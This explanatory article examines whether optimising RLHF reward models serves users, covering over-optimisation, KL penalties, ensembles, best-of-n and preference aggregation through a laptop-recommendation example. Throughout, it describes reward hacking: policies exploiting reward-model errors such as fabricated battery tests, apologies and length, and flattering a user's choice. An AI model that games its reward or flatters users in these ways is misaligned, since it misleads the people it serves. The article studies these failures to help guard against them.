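# Does optimising a reward model serve the users of AI assistants?

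## What does a reward model measure, and what counts as user welfare?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities they compute from the text so far. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text so that it can continue a document plausibly, then trains it further to answer requests. This second stage is called post-training, and one common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

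RLHF helps users only to the extent that responses with higher reward model scores are better for them, which they often are. To see where a higher score might not mean a better result, we can follow one request through training. A student asks an assistant to "recommend a laptop" without giving a budget or saying what she will use it for.

### From comparisons to a score

The developer has the assistant answer the request twice. Answer A names one laptop and gives two reasons. Answer B compares five laptops under headings. A rater, often hired by a data vendor, reads both and picks the better one.

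Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. A person who could not write a good buying guide can still tell which of two is better. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert describes three formats for this feedback: an eight-point scale without ties that Anthropic used for early Claude models, pairs of answers that OpenAI showed to ChatGPT users, and plain up or down votes. He says almost everyone reduces the data to pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

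Turning those pairs into scores takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states in its standard form for language models. If $x$ is the request and $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))\big)}.$$

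Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The developer adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The fitted model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

Only gaps between scores enter the formula, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The size of a gap reflects how predictably raters choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is for anyone. If 95% of raters prefer a recommendation with a tidier layout, the gap that fits is about 2.9. If only 60% prefer the recommendation that steers the student away from a machine too slow for her course, because the other 40% did not spot the problem, the gap is about 0.4, although avoiding that machine matters far more to her than a tidier layout.

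The formula also rules out circular preferences. If raters tend to prefer A to B and B to C, it implies that they prefer A to C, even if they don't. Lambert lists circular preferences among several ways in which real preferences break the axioms that would justify a single number. According to him, preferences also drift, even during labelling, depend on how the choice is framed, and have many dimensions. One score has to combine honesty, tone, format, length and the rater's own taste. He also points out that developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately because they want a better assistant, but accurate classification does not guarantee one.

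### From a score to a changed assistant

The developer now treats the assistant as a policy, a rule $\pi$ that assigns a probability to each possible answer, and changes it to raise the expected score. The starting point is the base model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, meaning the model as it stands before this step. Pure score-raising would push the policy towards whatever answer scores highest, including odd answers unlike anything the raters compared. So the standard objective charges for movement away from the base model:

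$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the base model and grows as the policy moves away from it. The developer chooses $\beta$, which sets how heavily the objective penalises that divergence.

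This problem has an exact solution. *EXACT* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative of the objective to zero while holding the probabilities to a total of one. The logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{base}}$ must then equal $r/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The solution multiplies each answer's base probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by the total, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities again sum to one. There is exactly one solution for any $\beta$ above zero.

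An example with invented numbers shows what it does. Suppose a third answer, C, is a clarifying question: "What is your budget, and what will you use it for?"

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Optimised, β = 10 | Optimised, β = 1 | Optimised, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one laptop, two reasons | 0.60 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| B: five laptops compared | 0.30 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
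| C: clarifying question | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

At $\beta=1$ the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.54, with a KL divergence of 0.16. At $\beta=0.25$ it reaches 1.96, with a divergence of 1.03. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 between B and A means that raters prefer B at odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73% of the time. Optimisation with $\beta=1$ multiplies the base model's odds of giving B rather than A by the same factor. With $\beta=0.25$ it multiplies them by the fourth power of that factor, about 55. The policy then gives B to nearly everyone, including people who, like 27% of raters, would have picked A. Whether one reward model can serve both groups is a separate problem.

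*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form through statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and through control theory in the 2000s. It notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the form. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives it a Bayesian reading, in which the base model acts as a prior belief about which answer to give and the reward acts as evidence. On this reading, the quality of the result depends on whether the reward is evidence about what the user needs. The same paper cautions that the algorithms used in practice only approximate the objective, so the formula describes what training aims at.

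A developer can also leave the policy alone and select among its answers. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n answers and the user sees the one that the reward model scores highest, so a larger n optimises the score more strongly. The two methods can behave alike. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting of 8,192 sampled answers per request and found the same pattern of improvement as the number of training comparisons grew. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β there means more optimisation.) Either method can lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls.

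### Four standards of success

Suppose the assistant answers the student with B, the five-way comparison. Whether this answer succeeds depends on which of four standards we apply, and people discussing alignment often switch between them.

The first is the reward score, a prediction of how raters would judge an answer. Developers train on it because they can get it immediately, for any answer, at almost no cost.

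Immediate approval is the user's reaction to reading the answer. The student clicks the thumbs-up or writes "thanks, that's great" after she has read the recommendation but before she has used the laptop.

The student's preferences on reflection are harder to define. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, offers a workable test through its definition of disempowerment. A person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. The paper uses these conditions because each can lead people to do things they later regret. A preference on reflection is therefore roughly one that the student would keep if someone corrected her false beliefs and gave her room to consult her own priorities.

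The last consideration is how things turn out for the user. In *Position*, which argues for optimising assistants for long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) define long-horizon outcomes as effects that can appear after the conversation ends, over days, weeks or longer. Their examples include less regret, steady progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. For the student, the outcome is whether the machine runs her software, lasts through her lectures and leaves her enough money for rent.

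In the laptop request, any of these can differ from its neighbours. Raters at their desks may like five-way comparisons and give one a high score, while the student, reading on her phone between classes, wanted one name and closes the window dissatisfied. Or she says that she has her heart set on a gaming laptop, and the assistant delights her by calling it an excellent choice. She would have chosen something else had she known that her course needs no graphics card and that the battery lasts three hours. In a different conversation, the assistant tells her that her present laptop only needs more memory. She was looking forward to a new one and clicks the thumbs-down, but then keeps the old machine happily for two years.

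Reflection and outcome can also diverge through luck. A recommendation may be sound given everything anyone could have known, yet the product's hinge can still snap in the fourth month. Judging an assistant by single outcomes would penalise it for bad luck and reward it for reckless advice that happened to work out. Luck averages out over many users, which is one reason to measure outcomes across a population.

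User welfare, unlike any one of these signals, is how well the assistant actually serves the user, meaning the value of the result minus the time, reading and effort it required of her. It is closest to the fourth standard, with the third as a check on luck. For many requests, the distinctions hardly matter. Anderson and colleagues, who criticise preference training, grant that it works well when people can judge success immediately, as with a clear explanation or working code. Their argument is about relationships, hard decisions and personal goals. A laptop purchase falls in between, since the student can judge the prose now but the advice only later. Some evidence suggests that approval and welfare do diverge in the personal cases. Sharma and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations that they flagged as potentially disempowering.

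### What a comparison of finished answers can miss

Even a careful rater sees the student's situation from an odd angle. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, explains that the standard set-up counts one request and one answer as the whole episode. Whatever the user has to do afterwards falls outside it. Several costs can go missing that way:

- Reading time. The rater reads both answers in full because that is the job. The student pays for every paragraph with her own time, and may need only the first.
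- Replying to questions. A rater who compares "What is your budget?" with a complete recommendation sees neither the effort of typing a reply nor the better recommendation that might follow it.
- Checking for errors. If answer B misstates a battery life and the rater does not look it up, the error costs B nothing in the comparison. The student either spends ten minutes checking the specifications or buys on a false figure.
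- Starting again. When an answer misses the point, the user has to work out what went wrong and rephrase the request.

Raters can notice some of this. A developer can instruct them to mark down padding or verify facts, and the reward model will then partly reflect those judgments. But raters have to imagine how padding and errors would affect the student, and they can seldom tell from her request how much of a hurry she is in.

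The user's effort also matters because she adapts to the assistant. Researchers model this with two ideas from game theory. A best response is the choice that gives a player the most when the other players' choices are fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others. For example, the student might type three vague words because the assistant always asks questions anyway, while the assistant always asks because requests are always vague. That can be an equilibrium even if both would do better with a fuller request and an immediate answer.

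### Human preferences among the other sources of reward

Developers now train assistants on more than human comparisons. For some tasks, a program can check whether a mathematical result is correct or code passes its tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Other rewards come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, often against a rubric (a written list of what a good answer should contain). Developers also write specifications or "constitutions" that describe how the assistant should behave, and generate training data from them. Lambert's textbook covers all of these alongside human preference data.

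*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* observes that the same KL-penalised objective covers both human-preference and verifiable rewards, and that only the source of $r$ differs. The arithmetic in the table therefore applies to rubric scores as well as learned ones, and the question of what the score represents applies to both.

Sharma and colleagues, the first two of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that post-training has evolved well beyond human feedback alone but that such feedback "continues to play a central role". They add that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Anderson and colleagues likewise describe today's models as mostly post-trained on short-horizon preference signals. Nobody outside the AI companies can quantify how large a role human preferences still play. Lambert notes that industrial RLHF is closed, so outsiders cannot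 check whether a finished model even reflects the instructions its raters received.

In his account, developers turn to preferences where there is no right answer to check against. For the laptop request, a program can verify that the recommended machine exists and costs what the assistant says. A rubric can cover whether the answer mentions battery life, and a specification can require the assistant to be candid about what it does not know. But whether this is the right laptop for this student is still a matter of judgement, so that part of the reward usually depends on a person's or a model's rating of which answer looks better.

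## Why can a higher reward leave the user worse off?

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those its raters compared. Optimisation makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, and these include both very good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. While the policy stays close to the base model, overrated answers are rare and most of the gain in score reflects a real improvement. Stronger optimisation can make overrated answers common, and the true value of the average answer then peaks and falls.

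Suppose the student who wants a laptop can get one of three answers. Half the time the base model gives a passable recommendation, 49% of the time a good one, and 1% of the time one that cites battery tests nobody ever ran. These are worth 1, 2 and 0 to her. The reward model scores the first two correctly, but raters liked the precise battery figures and didn't check them, so the third answer scores 3. With these invented numbers, the formula for the KL-penalised policy gives:

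| | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passable answer (value 1, reward 1) | 50% | 26% | 1% |
| Good answer (value 2, reward 2) | 49% | 70% | 47% |
| Invented tests (value 0, reward 3) | 1% | 4% | 52% |
| Average reward | 1.51 | 1.78 | 2.51 |
| Average true value | 1.48 | 1.66 | 0.95 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.13 | 2.01 |

At β = 1, the student is better off on average than with the base model, but at β = 0.25 she is worse off, even though the reward is the highest in the table. The developer might not have caught this with an ordinary accuracy test, because reward and true value have a correlation of 0.83 across the base model's answers.

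Best-of-n follows the same pattern. With four samples, the invented tests appear among them only 4% of the time, and the average true value rises to 1.86. With a hundred samples, they appear 63% of the time. The reward model scores them highest whenever they appear, so the average falls to 0.73.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a reward model came to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy exploited this so persistently that training collapsed. Policies also exploit answer length.

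Optimising an imperfect reward model doesn't always lower the true value of the answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-n does no harm. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the true value of the best-of-n answer can decline as n grows only if, somewhere among the high-scoring answers, a higher score goes with a lower average true value.

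### Experiments with a gold model

Measuring the fall with human raters is expensive, because every point on the curve needs fresh ratings of a differently optimised policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

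They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, setting that policy's average score to zero. Two curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here α and β are coefficients fitted separately for each method. α controls the early rise and β controls the later fall. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.

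Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1 when $d=2$ and returns to zero at $d=4$. To turn $d$ into a number of samples we need the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, which is $\log n-(n-1)/n$:

| d | Samples (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

With these coefficients, drawing six samples gives three quarters of the best possible gain. Losing the entire gain would take more samples than anyone would draw for a question about laptops.

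The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, which is about 20 with the same coefficients, and returns to zero at about 55. The later peak doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because a given $d$ means different amounts of optimisation for the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same change in score.

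Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it at n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It didn't improve the gold score available at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

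Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true score to answers unlike those in the training data, where the relation between reward and true score breaks down. Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. If the reward is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for higher reward still raises the true score, though by less than the reward. With equal variances, for instance, the true score rises on average by half as much.

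With a gold model, researchers can measure exactly what happens when a policy exploits the differences between two reward models, but not whether the better model tracks what users need. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since raters may choose answers that only appear to match what they want. If the raters behind the gold model had also missed the invented battery tests, the gold score would have kept rising while the student relied on a false figure when buying. Gold-model experiments therefore miss any error that the gold model and the proxy share. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) left out a comparison policy trained directly on their gold model because they found that strong enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

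### When does a KL penalty protect the user?

Whether staying close to the base model protects the user depends on how large the reward model's rare errors are and which answers they affect.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility of an answer and $X$ is the reward model's error. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as $x$ grows. If $X$ is heavy-tailed, huge errors are rare but still likely enough that optimisation can raise the reward through error rather than utility.

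Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a base model's answer by more than $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that gives an answer overrated by more than one million once in every 100,000 answers adds more than 10 to its average reward. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.0003, since nearly all its answers are unchanged. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, adding 10 to the average through errors alone would take a divergence of at least 50. The KL penalty would prevent that, but it has almost no effect on the first policy, which is no more useful than the base model.

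Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem that generalises the example. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target reward, however high, and any positive KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. When the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and true utility is light-tailed, the utility of such policies approaches a value no better than the base model's as the KL limit shrinks towards zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find these policies, and they think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together in ordinary training.

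They also prove that over-optimisation never sets in if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. Under these conditions, weakening the KL penalty raises expected utility without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case describes real reward models, using two open ones with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. When they scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one, the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Producing the best one they found 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. The catastrophic case looks unlikely for these models, though the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

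Yet Gao and colleagues' gold scores did fall. The likely explanation is that errors are not independent of answer quality, because reward models make their biggest mistakes on particular kinds of bad answer. Gui and colleagues show that with independent normal errors, best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. But if errors are larger for worse answers, the scores of bad answers spread more widely, and the highest score in a large sample probably belongs to a bad answer. In their simulations, best-of-n then did worse than choosing an answer at random. In one of the settings where performance fell, the reward model still ranked answers with 83% accuracy.

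Laidlaw and colleagues start from a weaker assumption that suits RLHF better. They require only that reward and true value have a positive correlation $r$ on the base model's own answers, and they assume nothing about answers that the base model seldom gives. Let $\Delta\tilde R$ be the policy's gain in average reward over the base model and $\Delta R$ its gain in true value, each divided by its standard deviation under the base model. For any policy that gives only answers the base model could give,

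$$\Delta R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta\tilde R-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}-1\right].$$

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the policy has moved. When the right-hand side is positive, the user must be better off than with the base model.

In the laptop example, the bound guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.14 at β = 1, and the actual gain is 0.18. At β = 0.25, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.57, and the actual loss is 0.53. Between those two settings, the KL divergence grows about 15-fold, while χ² grows more than 90-fold, from 0.28 to 26.7. χ² grows faster because it depends on how many times more probable the policy makes an answer, while KL depends on the logarithm of that ratio. χ² therefore increases much more when the policy turns a one-in-a-hundred answer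 into a common one.

Their RLHF experiment again treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered that to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a gap smaller than the spread between KL runs. Having some penalty mattered much more than which one. Optimisation gained about half a point at best, and lost about seven without a penalty.

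### Ensembles, fresh data and bounded rewards

A developer can train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three reward models give the answer with invented battery tests scores of 3, 2.9 and 0.5, and the good recommendation scores of 2, 2 and 1.9. The answer with invented tests ranks higher by the average (2.13 to 1.97), but the good recommendation ranks higher by the lowest score (1.9 to 0.5) and by the average minus half the variance (1.97 to 1.47).

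An ensemble helps only if at least one of its reward models detects the problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles outperform single reward models, and that they do better when their members are pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But all the members can share an error, and the policy then still exploits it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the optimised policy converges to the one that the true reward would produce, but that if the members share a bias, it converges to the one that the biased reward would produce. Adding more reward models wouldn't help the student if they had all learned from raters who never check battery figures. Ensembles also use extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via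 Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes addresses the problem more directly, because raters then see the answers the policy has drifted towards. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. With β = 0.25 and $d=20$, four rounds would add about 7 to a score of 5. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds get too short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the gains from retraining shrink over successive rounds.

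Putting a ceiling on the reward also helps. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares each new answer with reference answers and uses the average Bradley–Terry probability that the new one would win:

$$r_{\text{shaped}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)}.$$

With one reference answer, outscoring it by 3 gives a shaped reward of 0.95 and outscoring it by 6 gives 0.998, so doubling the lead adds less than 0.05. Because the shaped reward stays between 0 and 1, under a KL penalty it can't multiply the odds of one answer over another by more than $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 55 at β = 0.25. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case, but warn that it can distort tasks in which extreme outcomes matter, such as trading shares.

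But a ceiling doesn't change the order of the answers. The invented tests still score highest, and a developer who lowers β far enough will still get them. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so this kind of shaping doesn't affect it.

### Choosing less greedily among samples

Best-of-n suffers from the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth, and the answer with the highest reward is probably overrated in the same way. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose hedging against this. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with known true scores to find the point where further optimisation stops helping. The developer can then cap n at that point, or keep n fixed and use soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random with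 probabilities that rise with reward. In soft best-of-n, HedgeTune sets how steeply the probabilities rise.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single request and made the reward misleading only among the highest-scoring 5%. With about 50 or more samples, hedging improved the expected true reward by around 10% over plain best-of-n. However, calibrating the hedging requires true scores. A stronger but slower reward model or an LLM judge can supply them, but its errors then affect the calibration.

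Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the trade-off. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers, and let $C$ measure how rarely the base model gives the kind of answer we want. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of a policy that gives those answers by at most

$$\frac{C}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

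The first term is the risk of never sampling a good answer, and the second is the risk of selecting an error. With $C=10$ and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 1.03 at n = 10, 0.20 at n = 100 and 1.00 at n = 10,000.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, ignores answers below a threshold score and draws from the rest with weights that rise linearly with the score. A KL-penalised policy's weights rise exponentially, so it favours overrated answers more strongly. They prove that, for a fixed setting, inference-time pessimism guarantees a minimum quality that doesn't fall as more samples are drawn. A χ² penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, also produces linear weights.

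They tested both methods using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with four reward models and 8,192 samples per problem. The figures below are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the base model on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
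| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Most of the differences between methods are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 for MATH. The clear exception is the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where plain best-of-n made the answers worse and pessimism prevented the decline. The comparison slightly favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report its best setting but didn't tune n for best-of-n.

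Whether best-of-n needs replacing also depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is already optimal, up to a constant factor, for win rate, which is how often its answer beats another policy's. Win rate doesn't measure the size of each win or loss, so a method could do well on it and still occasionally give the student very bad advice.

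### How large is the effect with current reward models?

Picking the highest-reward answer from a modest number of samples usually does little harm on tasks with checkable answers. Gui and colleagues examined public data covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following, with 32 answers per request. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, more samples rarely made the results worse, and did so only on code. They also generated 256 answers per mathematics problem and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically supported fall as the number of samples grew. When they hid the question, accuracy with one reward model clearly fell, from a peak at four samples to 6 percentage points lower at 256.

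These results don't cover heavy optimisation. Best-of-256 has a KL divergence of only about 4.5 from the original policy, and reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) followed policies trained on rubrics, which replace human comparisons with written criteria, and tested them on separate benchmarks. Benchmark scores still peaked and then fell in both the medical and science runs. The medical score fell from 31.2% around step 240 to about 28% by step 600, while the training score on the rubrics rose to 72%. The science score fell 22 points from its peak.

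Better reward models raise the peak only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The formula also suggests that $K$ should grow with $\log M$, because optimising further can't add to the achievable gain and risks over-optimisation.

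Standard tests of reward models can miss the danger because they average over all answers, while optimisation favours those with the highest scores. Gui and colleagues calculate that when the highest-scoring of 64 answers is selected, it comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, reports that reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation tests, but that the advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained policies against them.

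A reward model can also fail by giving the same score to answers of different quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90, but the judge gives all four its top score. The choice between them is then random, and the expected quality is 0.74. The user is no worse off than with a single answer, but she gains nothing from the extra samples.

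## Can one reward model serve users who want different things?

A reward model gives each answer the same score no matter who is asking. When users disagree, the higher-scoring answer can serve them worse on average. Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but little about how strongly they prefer it.

Suppose many students ask for a laptop recommendation, and each answer has a utility from 0 to 1 for each student. Answer A, which recommends a heavy machine with a graphics card, has a utility of 1 for the 30% of students whose courses need the card and 0 for the rest. Answer B, which recommends a lighter machine, has a utility of 0 for that 30% and 0.2 for the other 70%. The average utility of A is 0.30 and that of B is 0.14, so if everyone must get the same answer, it should be A.

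In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user follows her own Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two answers' scores is β times the gap between their utilities for her. β measures how closely her choices follow her utilities and is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. At β = 5, the students who need a graphics card choose A 99.3% of the time, and the others choose B 73.1% of the time, so B wins about 51.4% of all comparisons. The reward model scores B higher, and optimisation favours it even though its average utility is less than half of A's.

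This happens because the choice curve flattens as the difference in utility grows. A difference of 0.2 moves the probability of a student's choice 23 percentage points away from 50%, while a difference of 1 moves it 49 points. The students who need the card have five times as much at stake as the others but only about twice the influence on the win rate.

No analysis of the win rate can recover the missing information. If every student preferred B by just 0.011, B would also win 51.4% of comparisons, and B would then be the right answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that populations with the same win rate but different right answers exist for any choice curve that isn't a straight line.

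A second comparison from each person would help. If students chose between A and B twice, without remembering their first choice, they would repeat it 72% of the time in the divided population and 50% in the nearly indifferent one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly she feels.

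### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by a method's distortion, a term from voting theory. They divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility the method achieves, and take the largest value of that ratio across all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the laptop example, always giving B yields a ratio of 0.30/0.14, or 2.14, so a method that does so has a distortion of at least that.

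They prove that when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The proof extends the laptop example to many answers. A small minority values one special answer at 1, and everyone else slightly likes all the other answers. With the right group sizes, every pair of answers splits the users exactly 50–50. Even with unlimited users, a method then sees only coin tosses and can't tell which answer is special.

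| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for reward-model training with no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Sharper choices make the guarantee worse. A user who always picks her favourite reveals nothing about whether she prefers it strongly or barely.

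These bounds assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that we can add them across people. They also assume that everyone has the same β and that the policy can give any mix of answers to the request. The benchmark is the best policy within the KL limit, so distortion excludes losses from the base model's bias.

### Reward models and the Borda count

The last column of the table relies on a link between reward models and a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against answers drawn at random from the pool. Halpern and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda score if it has unlimited data and can set each answer's reward independently. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual rate, because otherwise changing that answer's reward would improve the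 fit. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so answers that win more often get higher rewards.

The ranking therefore depends on which answers the developer puts in the pool. Adding several paraphrases of one answer changes what the other answers are compared with, and can change their scores even though nobody's preferences have changed. Real reward models have a further weakness because they must score all answers with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every rater prefers one answer to another, but the fitted model ranks the other higher.

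With a KL limit, dependence on the pool can do far more damage. Suppose 97% of students value answer C at 1, D at 0.2 and E at 0, while the other 3% value E at 1 and both C and D at 0. At β = 5, D beats E in 71% of direct comparisons, but E beats C 3.6% of the time and D beats C 3.2% of the time. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores E above D.

That does no harm if the policy can give C. But suppose the base model almost never gives C, and the KL limit is too tight for training to make it common. That leaves D and E, and training favours E. Average utility is then about 0.03, whereas D would have given 0.19.

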